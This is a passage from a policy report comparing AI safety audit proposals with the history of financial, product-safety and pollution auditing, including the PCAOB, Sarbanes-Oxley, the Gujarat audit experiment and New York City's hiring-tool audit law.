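Before 1933, American companies could also choose whether to let an outsider examine them, because no federal law required ordinary companies to publish accounts or hire an auditor. Many did so anyway because lenders and investors wanted some assurance. Brundage and colleagues trace modern financial auditing to the 19th century, when foreign money was financing US railroads. By the late 1920s, most companies on the New York Stock Exchange had an auditor, but many still didn't publish basic figures such as total sales.

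The companies with the most to hide could limit auditors' access. Americans invested heavily in the businesses of Ivar Kreuger, a Swedish match manufacturer who kept most of his group's books to himself. After Kreuger died in 1932, accountants found that many of the group's assets did not exist.

### Judging the investment or judging the disclosure

The states had begun regulating share sales earlier, and some judged the investment itself. Under a 1911 Kansas law, an official could block a sale if he thought the company's plans were unfair or did not promise investors a fair return. Some states kept this power for decades. In 1980, Massachusetts at first barred its residents from buying into Apple's initial public offering because it considered the shares too risky.

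Congress took a different approach in the Securities Act of 1933, which requires a company selling securities to the public to file a detailed statement that includes audited accounts. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and required regular reports from companies already on the market. Neither law lets the SEC block a bad investment that the company has described honestly. A company can sell shares even if it has never made a profit and may never make one, as long as it discloses this. The 1933 Act also forbids sellers from claiming that the government has approved an investment.

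However, both laws punished false statements from the start. Under the 1933 Act, investors can sue over an important fact that the company misstated or left out. They can also sue the auditor if the error was in the part it certified. Deliberately making a false statement is a crime. An equivalent AI law would punish a developer for lying about the result of a hacking test, but not for releasing a model that was good at hacking.

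Detailed rules came later. The SEC had the power to write accounting standards but mostly left the job to the profession, which began issuing them in 1939. Auditing methods were also unsettled. In 1938, an executive at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, discovered that it had fraudulently reported about $19 million of inventory and customer debts that did not exist. Its auditors had not counted the inventory or written to the customers, because normal practice didn't require them to. The profession then made both checks standard.

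The United States required financial audits before it had agreed on how to do them. This precedent suggests that AI audits need not wait for better standards, although investors lost money because of some of the early mistakes.

The closest thing in this history to a staged regime came in the 1970s. After the Watergate investigations exposed secret corporate payments, the SEC invited companies to investigate themselves and disclose what they found, and suggested that those that did so would be less likely to face enforcement. More than 400 companies admitted to questionable payments worth over $300 million. Disclosure with little threat of punishment had revealed a much larger problem than anyone outside the companies could have shown. Within a few years, in 1977, Congress banned bribery of foreign officials and required public companies to keep accurate books and adequate internal controls.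 Congress acted because the numbers were shocking, not because anyone had scheduled enforceable rules in advance.

### Enron and the auditors' own auditors

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after using outside partnerships to keep debts off its books. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues, so it was partly checking work it had helped design. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, and the firm collapsed after a criminal conviction in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

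Audit firms had until then mostly policed one another through peer review, and Deloitte had given Andersen a clean review at about the time Enron failed. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, 69 years after the first Securities Act. The new law restricted the consulting work that auditors could sell to audit clients, made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, and put audit firms under public oversight. A government that plans to start with disclosure and add enforcement later should not expect enforcement to follow automatically.

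### Reporting a weakness before it causes an error

Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the routines that keep its accounts accurate, and publish their conclusion every year. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to give its own opinion on those controls. Larger companies began doing both in late 2004. Managers of smaller companies began reporting in 2007, but Congress permanently exempted those companies from needing the auditor's opinion in 2010.

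A company has to disclose a "material weakness" if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls would miss a significant error, whether or not one has occurred. For example, one employee might be able to both add a supplier to the payment system and approve payments to that supplier. If the sums are large enough, the company has to disclose the weakness and can't call its controls effective, even if the employee is honest and the accounts are correct.

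Under a similar rule for AI, the developer that skipped its cyber test would have to disclose that a manager could reuse an old result without anyone stopping the release. The rule would apply even if the new model later turned out to be harmless. An auditor can establish that this weakness exists without measuring how dangerous the model is, which is a considerable advantage while the tests are unreliable.

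Section 404(b) falls between a transparency audit and a compliance audit. The auditor has to say whether the controls are effective, which amounts to a pass-or-fail judgment, but section 404 sets no fine for weak controls that a company reports honestly. The SEC can still use the 1977 law against bad cases, but most of the pressure comes from people who read the reports.

That pressure can be substantial. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk and Cost of Equity* (Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2009) compared unaudited disclosures from before section 404 took effect with the audit opinions that followed. When an auditor confirmed that a company's controls had changed, the annual return investors demanded for holding its shares changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. For a company with $1 billion of equity, that is $5 million to $15 million a year.

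The exemption for smaller companies gives some idea of what the auditor adds to the managers' own report. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates how many exempt companies failed to report weak controls between 2007 and 2014. The exemption saved these companies a total of $388 million in audit fees. But those with unreported weaknesses tended not to fix them, which lowered their future earnings by an estimated $719 million. These figures are rough because they depend on a model of which companies had hidden weaknesses, but they suggest that the companies themselves lost more by disclosing without an auditor than they saved in fees.

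Auditors also miss many problems. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, and found that only a minority had reported a weakness while the accounts were wrong. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) still lists audits of internal controls among the areas with recurring faults.

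### Twelve months to fix a private criticism

Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. The board inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

The first part of an inspection report describes faults in particular audits and is public from the start. It names the audit firm, but the board decided early on to withhold the name of the audited company, according to the PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, so investors can't tell which accounts deserve less trust.

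The second part covers the firm's quality control, such as how it trains and supervises its staff, and any criticisms in it begin as private. The PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) describes what happens next:

1. The firm has 12 months from the date of the report to show that it has dealt with each criticism.
2. PCAOB staff assess the firm's efforts and make a recommendation.
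3. The board decides whether the firm has done enough.
4. A firm that disagrees has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review.
5. Unless the SEC overturns the decision, the PCAOB publishes the criticism.

The delay in publishing criticisms gives the audit firm more reason to fix the problem. Suppose a fix costs $5 million and publication would cost the firm $20 million in lost business. If the PCAOB published immediately, the firm would lose most of the $20 million whatever it did next. With the delay, it can avoid that loss by spending $5 million. But clients choose their auditors without this information for at least a year, and they never learn about the criticisms that firms fix.

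Someone also has to judge whether a firm has actually fixed a problem. The PCAOB staff discussion paper *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations* examines 34 firms. Unsuccessful responses included an unsupported claim that all staff took due care, and a training course for quality reviewers that only two of the seven relevant partners attended. Firms did better when they combined compulsory new procedures with training and monitoring. They were also far more likely to satisfy the board on a first criticism than on a recurring one.

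The process can be very slow. The first criticisms of a major firm to become public were of Deloitte, according to Cooley's *PCAOB Eviscerates Deloitte*. The PCAOB wrote them in a 2008 report about audits from 2007, but the public didn't see them until 2011. On that timetable, readers of an AI audit would learn about weak safety testing years after the developer had retired the model. But the PCAOB still carries out its threat to publish. PCAOB (2026) announced on September 1 that it had published further parts of two old reports because the problems remained.

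Publishing criticism of an audit firm matters only if it harms the firm. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (2017) used 158 published reports from 2004 to 2012 and found that the number of criticisms affected whether small audit firms gave up their PCAOB registration, which they need to audit public companies. Large firms have more reputation to lose but are harder to replace. Deloitte found it harder to keep and attract clients after the PCAOB censured it in 2007, although there is little evidence that its audits were worse than those of its main rivals. So clients react to bad news about an auditor, but their reaction may be a poor guide to the quality of its work.

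### Did investors trust the accounts more?

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether the new oversight made company accounts more believable. They measured how much share prices moved when annual earnings differed from analysts' forecasts. If investors trust the figures more, a surprise of the same size should move the price further.

The PCAOB phased in its inspections, which gave the researchers groups to compare. It made limited inspections of the four largest audit firms in 2003 and began full inspections in 2004, taking three years to work through the small firms. For the large firms, the researchers compared clients with foreign companies that traded on US exchanges but whose auditors were outside the first inspections. For the small firms, they compared clients of auditors inspected earlier with clients of those inspected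 later.

The share price response to earnings news rose by almost 20% among US clients of large audit firms. A surprise that had previously moved a share price by 2% would now move it by about 2.4%. The change became statistically significant once the PCAOB had released its reports on the 2003 inspections, and it grew after the full inspections. The response also rose significantly among clients of small audit firms.

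Neither Enron nor Section 404 seems to explain the increase. All companies had reason to clean up their accounts after Enron, especially Andersen's former clients, but the increase was not concentrated among those clients. The effect was even stronger among companies exempt from Section 404's requirement for an auditor's opinion on controls.

This is good evidence that inspecting auditors can make their work more credible, but weaker evidence for publishing findings without penalties. The PCAOB's creation introduced inspections, new standards and the power to punish together, and Gipper and colleagues could not separate the effects of each. They also did not weigh the benefits against the costs.

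### The latest inspection results

The PCAOB's most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the figures that the PCAOB published in August for the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
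|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so these rates don't estimate how many audits are bad overall, and they can change if inspectors choose differently. The Big Four's rate was also fairly low earlier, at 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025).

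George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the firms improved this much. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%, and that a fall from 20% to 8% had a 1 in 14,000 chance of happening by luck. He also notes that the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. One explanation is that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings. The firms explain the fall differently. EY, for example, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

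Kramer admits he is speculating, and outsiders cannot settle the matter because the law keeps firms' challenges to draft reports secret. This secrecy has created another information asymmetry, although the PCAOB exists to reduce the one between auditors and the public.

There are reasons to worry about the PCAOB's independence. The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish it, but the Senate removed that provision from the bill. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, and the new chair is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million, CFO Dive reported. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges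 Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

The PCAOB is still far better funded than any comparable body in AI. It has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, subject to the SEC's agreement (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The US government's AI testing centre receives $11 million, about a thirtieth of that. PCAOB inspectors also continue to find many faults elsewhere, including in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*).

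### Which of finance's advantages does AI have?

AI safety lacks the settled rules that accounting now has. Brundage and colleagues report that organisations disagree about what counts as a dangerous ability, and that the criteria for passing a test are often unstated. Finance also lacked detailed rules in 1933, so the lack of rules in AI safety is a better argument against compliance audits than against transparency audits. But accountants in 1933 already shared double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction twice so that many mistakes show up as totals that don't match. If two AI evaluators get different results from the same model, there may be no similar way to find out which one made the mistake.

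Financial auditors measure errors in money, so they can add up small ones and judge whether the total is large enough to change an investor's decision, often starting from a rule of thumb such as 5% of profit. AI auditors can count incidents or measure computing power, but they have no common unit for adding a low refusal rate on biology questions to a poorly guarded server. Deciding which findings are important enough to report therefore takes much more judgement and gives the company more room to dispute those decisions.

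A financial auditor can also check many figures with someone outside the company, for example by asking the bank how much cash is in an account. An AI auditor can check much less this way. A cloud provider could confirm how much computing power a developer rented, but no outsider has a record of whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Even with outside confirmation, financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, and AI auditors will probably find fraud harder to detect.

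Audits of public companies' accounts may be the wrong model for some AI audits. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine US audit regimes and found that public bodies do more of the auditing when risks are uncertain, claims are expensive to verify, the information is sensitive, and outsiders could be badly hurt. All four are true of frontier AI. In aviation, officials help to design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, and that audits of governance and security be left mainly to private firms under public oversight. The paper describes who does what in each industry but does not measure which arrangement works best. Its findings are still a reason to be careful with proposals for a PCAOB-style overseer of AI auditors, which would check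 the auditors' work without necessarily testing any models itself.

Financial disclosure also reaches investors who have money at stake and can act on it within minutes by selling their shares, which is why researchers could see the effect of PCAOB inspections in share prices. AI developers have investors too, but much of the danger from their models falls on people who own no shares. A regulator, an insurer or a large customer would have to do much of what investors do in finance, and no share price would show whether they were doing it.

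AI has only part of finance's protection against false statements. California's SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million. A developer that misled its investors could also face a securities case, but that would compensate the investors, not the victims of an attack. Since 1933, investors have been able to sue American auditors over accounts the auditors certified. It is much less clear whether an AI auditor who carelessly approved a false safety report would be liable to the people the model later harmed.

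## What do product-safety and pollution audits show about auditors the firm pays?

Financial auditors give an opinion on a company's accounts, but in some industries a private certifier decides whether a product can go on sale. The manufacturer usually chooses and pays the certifier.

In the European Union, makers of riskier medical devices need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products. In the United States, private bodies certify many radio devices, and a public agency supervises them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of an aircraft maker's employees approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf, while the company still pays their salaries.

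Governments use these arrangements because they have too few experts to examine everything themselves, and AI regulators have the same problem.

### Implants, peanuts and aircraft

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. The auditors assessed PIP's quality system, but they never looked at the business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder later told police that staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. In March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures, French officials inspected the factory and found containers of the wrong silicone. They took the implants off the market within weeks, but by then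 about 300,000 women had them.

The problem in this case was missing information, since officials acted quickly once they had it. The auditors also had no clear duty to look for it. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general obligation to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. EU rules now require an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

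In 2008, an auditor from the inspection company AIB International rated the Peanut Corporation of America's plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior." The audit was meant to reassure customers such as Kellogg, but the peanut company paid for it. The auditor had less than a day to inspect the plant. He was an expert on fresh produce who did not know that peanuts easily carry salmonella, and the audit did not require him to test for it. The peanut company's own tests had found salmonella several times, and it had shipped the products anyway. The outbreak that followed killed nine people and made more than 700 ill.

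Here too, the company had information that outsiders lacked. Georgia's state inspectors had also visited the plant and noted only minor problems, so a public inspector who couldn't see the test results did no better than a private one. The US Food and Drug Administration got those results only during the outbreak, by using a law against bioterrorism. But Nestlé, which would suffer if its inspectors missed something, had sent them to the plant in 2002 and decided not to buy from it.

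Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but some of the FAA staff assessing the aircraft did not know this. A congressional investigation found that several of the employees acting for the FAA did not tell the agency about a simulator test they knew of, in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic.

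So before the first crash, the FAA lacked information that its own delegates had. After the crash, it knew of the danger but did not enforce. In December 2018 it estimated that without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It had told pilots how to respond to the fault, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, blame inadequate funding for the FAA's weak oversight, and note that government inspectors had repeatedly reported the weakness before the crashes.

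These cases are famous because they went badly, so they are weak evidence of how often auditors mislead people when paid by the firms they audit. Measuring that requires someone to repeat the auditors' work and compare the results.

### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers did this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court had required heavily polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

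The system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor that filed false reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and almost nobody checked the work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

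Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They randomly put 233 of them under the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
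3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

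| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

("Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but levels were above the limit in 59% of the back-checks. Auditors seem to have made up figures low enough to keep the plant out of trouble but not low enough to look suspicious. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

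Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants it audited under the new rules. So the result doesn't seem to be due to better auditors volunteering for the new system. This suggests that the problem was the auditors' incentives more than their skill or honesty.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a separate report on the project, gives averages for one measure of organic pollution in water of about 300 milligrams per litre under the old system and 150 under the new one. Average particle levels fell from over 250 parts per million to under 200,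 still above the limit of 150.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. The changes probably also depended on one another. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could take the fixed fee and then a bribe from the plant.

### Better information or the threat of punishment?

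The Gujarat audits had some features of a transparency audit. Auditors reported measurements to the regulator, and the experiment added no penalty for polluting. But the regulator already had severe powers, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants. Plants probably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to see accurate figures and act on them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that honest audits make existing enforcement work better, but it doesn't show that they would work without enforcement.

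A second experiment, run at the same time, suggests that more frequent inspections may not be enough to reduce pollution. The project hired recent retirees from the regulator to inspect a random half of a larger group of plants more often. Inspections rose from 1.39 to 3.14 per plant per year, and formal citations for violations more than doubled. But costly penalties such as closures did not rise significantly, and pollution did not clearly fall. Duflo and colleagues think the effect was weak because an inspection was still several steps away from a sanction. The regulator may also have already known about the worst polluters, in which case it learned little from more visits.

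These inspection results were preliminary, and the estimated fall in pollution was about half that from the audit reforms, so the difference could be partly chance. But the results fit the rest of the experiment, where companies responded to information they expected to have consequences.

The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but they needed a court's permission and did not introduce them until January 2015. They adopted random assignment and fixed fees but left out the on-site back-checks. These were still missing in 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that helped fund the research. Officials gave no reason, but the brief suggests that the cause may have been a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Two other states considered similar schemes but did not adopt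 them.

Back-checks cost only about $180 per plant per year, and doing the audits properly cost about $400 more than before. A tentative estimate put the value of the reduction in pollution at $7,275 per plant, but the estimates were too uncertain to show that the benefits exceeded the costs.

### Would the same reforms work for AI?

AI auditors that want a developer to hire them again have the same conflict of interest. Gujarat's experience suggests that qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence aren't enough to overcome this if nobody repeats the auditor's work.

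Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of similar plants and dozens of audit firms that could each do the job. There are only a few frontier developers, and few organisations have the skills to audit them. A lottery could easily choose an auditor that has worked closely with the developer or one that lacks the right expertise. A regulator could instead choose from a short list after removing auditors with conflicts of interest. This would be less random but would still stop the developer from shopping for a lenient auditor.

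Central payment is easier to copy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would convene the founding members and provide the first money. An auditor paid this way would depend less on any one developer, but if the companies jointly control the fund, they could still favour auditors that are lenient towards the whole industry. In Gujarat, by contrast, the researchers controlled both the money and the assignments.

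Back-checks would work for some AI findings. Suppose an auditor reports the results of 50 tests and has invented five of them. A second team that repeats ten tests at random has a 69% chance of picking at least one invented result. The second team needs access to the same version of the model. Some test results vary between runs, so a small difference would not prove dishonesty. Interviews are much harder to repeat, because an engineer who has already spoken to one auditor may say something different to the next. The second team could at least check the first team's notes and recordings.

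Concern for their reputations may also make AI auditors lie less than pollution auditors did in Gujarat. The experiment there covered small and medium-sized plants, whose auditors were private firms competing heavily on price. Larger plants had to use engineering colleges and similar institutions. The researchers suspected that these institutions misreported less because they cared more about their reputations, but had no data on this. Frontier AI auditors also have reputations to protect, but they depend on a few companies for access and future work, which the engineering colleges presumably did not.

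### When governments do the auditing themselves

The Gujarat reforms kept private auditors but gave a public body control over who audited whom. In some industries, governments go further and do much of the auditing themselves. Stein and colleagues compared nine audit regimes, which cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial products, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

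They found that governments do more of the auditing when risks are serious and hard to check, and they turned this pattern into a three-step decision. A regulator first asks how critical the audit is by those two measures. A highly critical audit calls for a public body or an auditor it appoints. If the audit is less critical, the regulator asks who could do it most efficiently, given the number of audits and the skills they require. It then chooses the type of auditor that fits those answers. For example, there are too many kinds of radio device for officials to test every one, and a faulty one usually does limited harm, so private bodies can do most of the testing.

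For AI, this would mean that officials are present when auditors examine a model's internals, while private firms could run standard tests through the public version of the model. Stein and colleagues consider a company-chosen auditor suitable only when the risks are well understood and the test is standardised, conditions that the most worrying AI risks do not meet. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this work.

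The comparison uses rough proxies, such as the length of technical standards as a measure of how uncertain a risk is. Aviation ranks high for public involvement, but Boeing's delegated staff still knew important things that the FAA did not. A government that wants the benefits of public auditing has to give its officials the time and access to do it.

### Four ways to make AI auditors more independent

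Proposals for AI differ mainly in who chooses the auditor, who pays it, and what happens to an auditor that is too lenient.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | What a lenient auditor could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private regulators | Developer, from a list | Developer | Its licence |
| Overseer of private auditors | Usually the developer | Developer | Its registration or reputation |
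| Public auditors | Government | Taxpayers or a levy on developers | Public trust |
| Compulsory insurance | Developer chooses the insurer | Developer, through premiums | Its own money |

Hadfield, who worked with OpenAI, and Clark, who worked at Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets. A government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Companies must buy regulation from one of these regulators, but they can choose which one and can switch. The regulators compete on cost and convenience, and they have a reason to invest in better tools for monitoring AI. Several recent bills use a version of this idea, with licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs).

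The main objection to private regulators is that developers will prefer a lenient one, as plants in Gujarat preferred a lenient auditor. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI in 2026, calls this a key design flaw in IVO schemes. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the risk that private regulators will help their customers cheat, but answer that the government can measure the regulators' results and revoke the licences of those that perform badly. They add that the government might have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and that the regulators would have a commercial reason to report one another.

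This answer is convincing for accidents that happen often enough to count, but much weaker for rare disasters. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 1% of properly tested models have a serious incident within a year, compared with 2% of poorly tested ones, and that each private regulator covers five models. A careful regulator would then have one incident every 20 years on average and a lax one every 10, so a government could need decades to tell them apart. It would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires the technical knowledge the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. Hadfield and Clark also accept that competition is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI.

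Private firms could keep auditing developers while a public or independent board inspects the auditors, as the PCAOB does in finance. Developers would still choose their auditors, but leniency would be riskier for the auditors. However, the board might check only whether auditors followed their procedures, not whether their conclusions were right. TÜV Rheinland's auditors, for example, could have filled in every form correctly and still missed the industrial silicone.

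An overseer could avoid this by repeating a sample of the auditors' tests and examining original records, much as back-checks did in Gujarat. But back-checks were the part of the reform that the regulator left out, and the FAA had far fewer staff than the delegates it supervised. An overseer under pressure may cut this work first, so a law that creates one should probably require and fund a minimum share of repeated tests.

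If officials audit developers themselves, developers can't choose their auditors or threaten to replace them next year. The usual objection is that governments can't recruit enough good engineers. Hadfield and Clark add that even if governments could, public employees would have weaker incentives to invent new regulatory tools. Stein and colleagues would let officials bring in outside experts, with industry fees paying part of the cost. The number of audits might be manageable because there are so few frontier developers.

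That seems realistic for a government willing to pay for hundreds of specialists, but the US testing centre's $11 million would cover little of the cost. Officials who are independent of developers may still be reluctant, for political reasons, to criticise a company their government depends on. Georgia's inspectors also showed that public inspectors don't help much if they can't get the evidence.

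**Insurers in place of hired auditors.** The AI Frontiers essay proposes that governments require developers to carry liability insurance. An auditor that wrongly approves a dangerous model may lose some reputation, but an insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay claims. This gives the insurer a direct reason to find out how risky the developer is. The insurer can charge careless developers more, require particular safeguards, or refuse coverage.

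Property insurers paid to develop safety standards for electrical equipment, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). Trout, who works for a company that sells insurance against AI risks, also cites nuclear power, where by the 1970s insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years. That turned out to be roughly right, while the latest government report had estimated one per 20,000.

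Insurers may know too little to do the job for AI. They can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), nobody can independently distinguish a frontier company with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. Trout replies that insurers can test AI systems directly and fairly cheaply, which they could never do with a reactor accident, and that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on questionnaires. But CSIS says cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and, in its view, never developed a proper way to verify customers' security.

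A bigger difficulty is that an insurer cares only about losses it has agreed to cover. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million, so it would not spend more than that to prevent the disaster. Trout reports that the largest AI companies already can't buy enough cover for more ordinary lawsuits. He suggests that developers form a mutual, a non-profit insurer they own together, so that each would have a financial interest in the others' safety. If they refuse, the government could make cover compulsory and create a joint pool to provide it. Either arrangement would raise the amount the insurer could lose, but probably not to the full cost of a catastrophe.

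Insurers can also reduce their losses without making anything safer. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by the insurer have stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout proposes that the law require disclosure and make clear who is liable, so an insurance scheme would need its own transparency rules.

Most insurers would still have to hire specialists to examine a frontier developer. These specialists would do much the same work as an IVO, but their client would lose money if they missed something. Nestlé's inspectors were in the same position when they visited the peanut plant.

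## What happened when New York City and the European Union required published audits?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools but sets no pass mark, so these are close to pure transparency audits. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to publish yearly audits of their compliance with the act, and the European Commission can fine platforms that violate it.

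### What New York requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people who apply for a job or promotion. It took effect in July 2023, after two delays. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor each year, post a summary of the audit on its website, and tell applicants about the tool. The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 a day for failing to do so. But an employer can keep using a tool even if the audit shows bias, as long as the employer publishes the figures.

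The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 80 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. Auditors calculate a ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but does not adopt the 0.8 threshold.

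If a tool gives applicants scores instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) criticise measures like this in *Auditing the Audits* for not matching how employers use the tools. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But the employer may interview only the top 20, and if 16 of those are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

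### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these audits as a determined job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice telling applicants about the tool. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

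These numbers are low, but Wright and colleagues could not say how many employers had broken the law. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that, under the city's rules, a tool does this if its output is the only factor in a decision, the most important factor, or one that overrides the others. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only the one that gave its score more weight than any other factor would need an audit.

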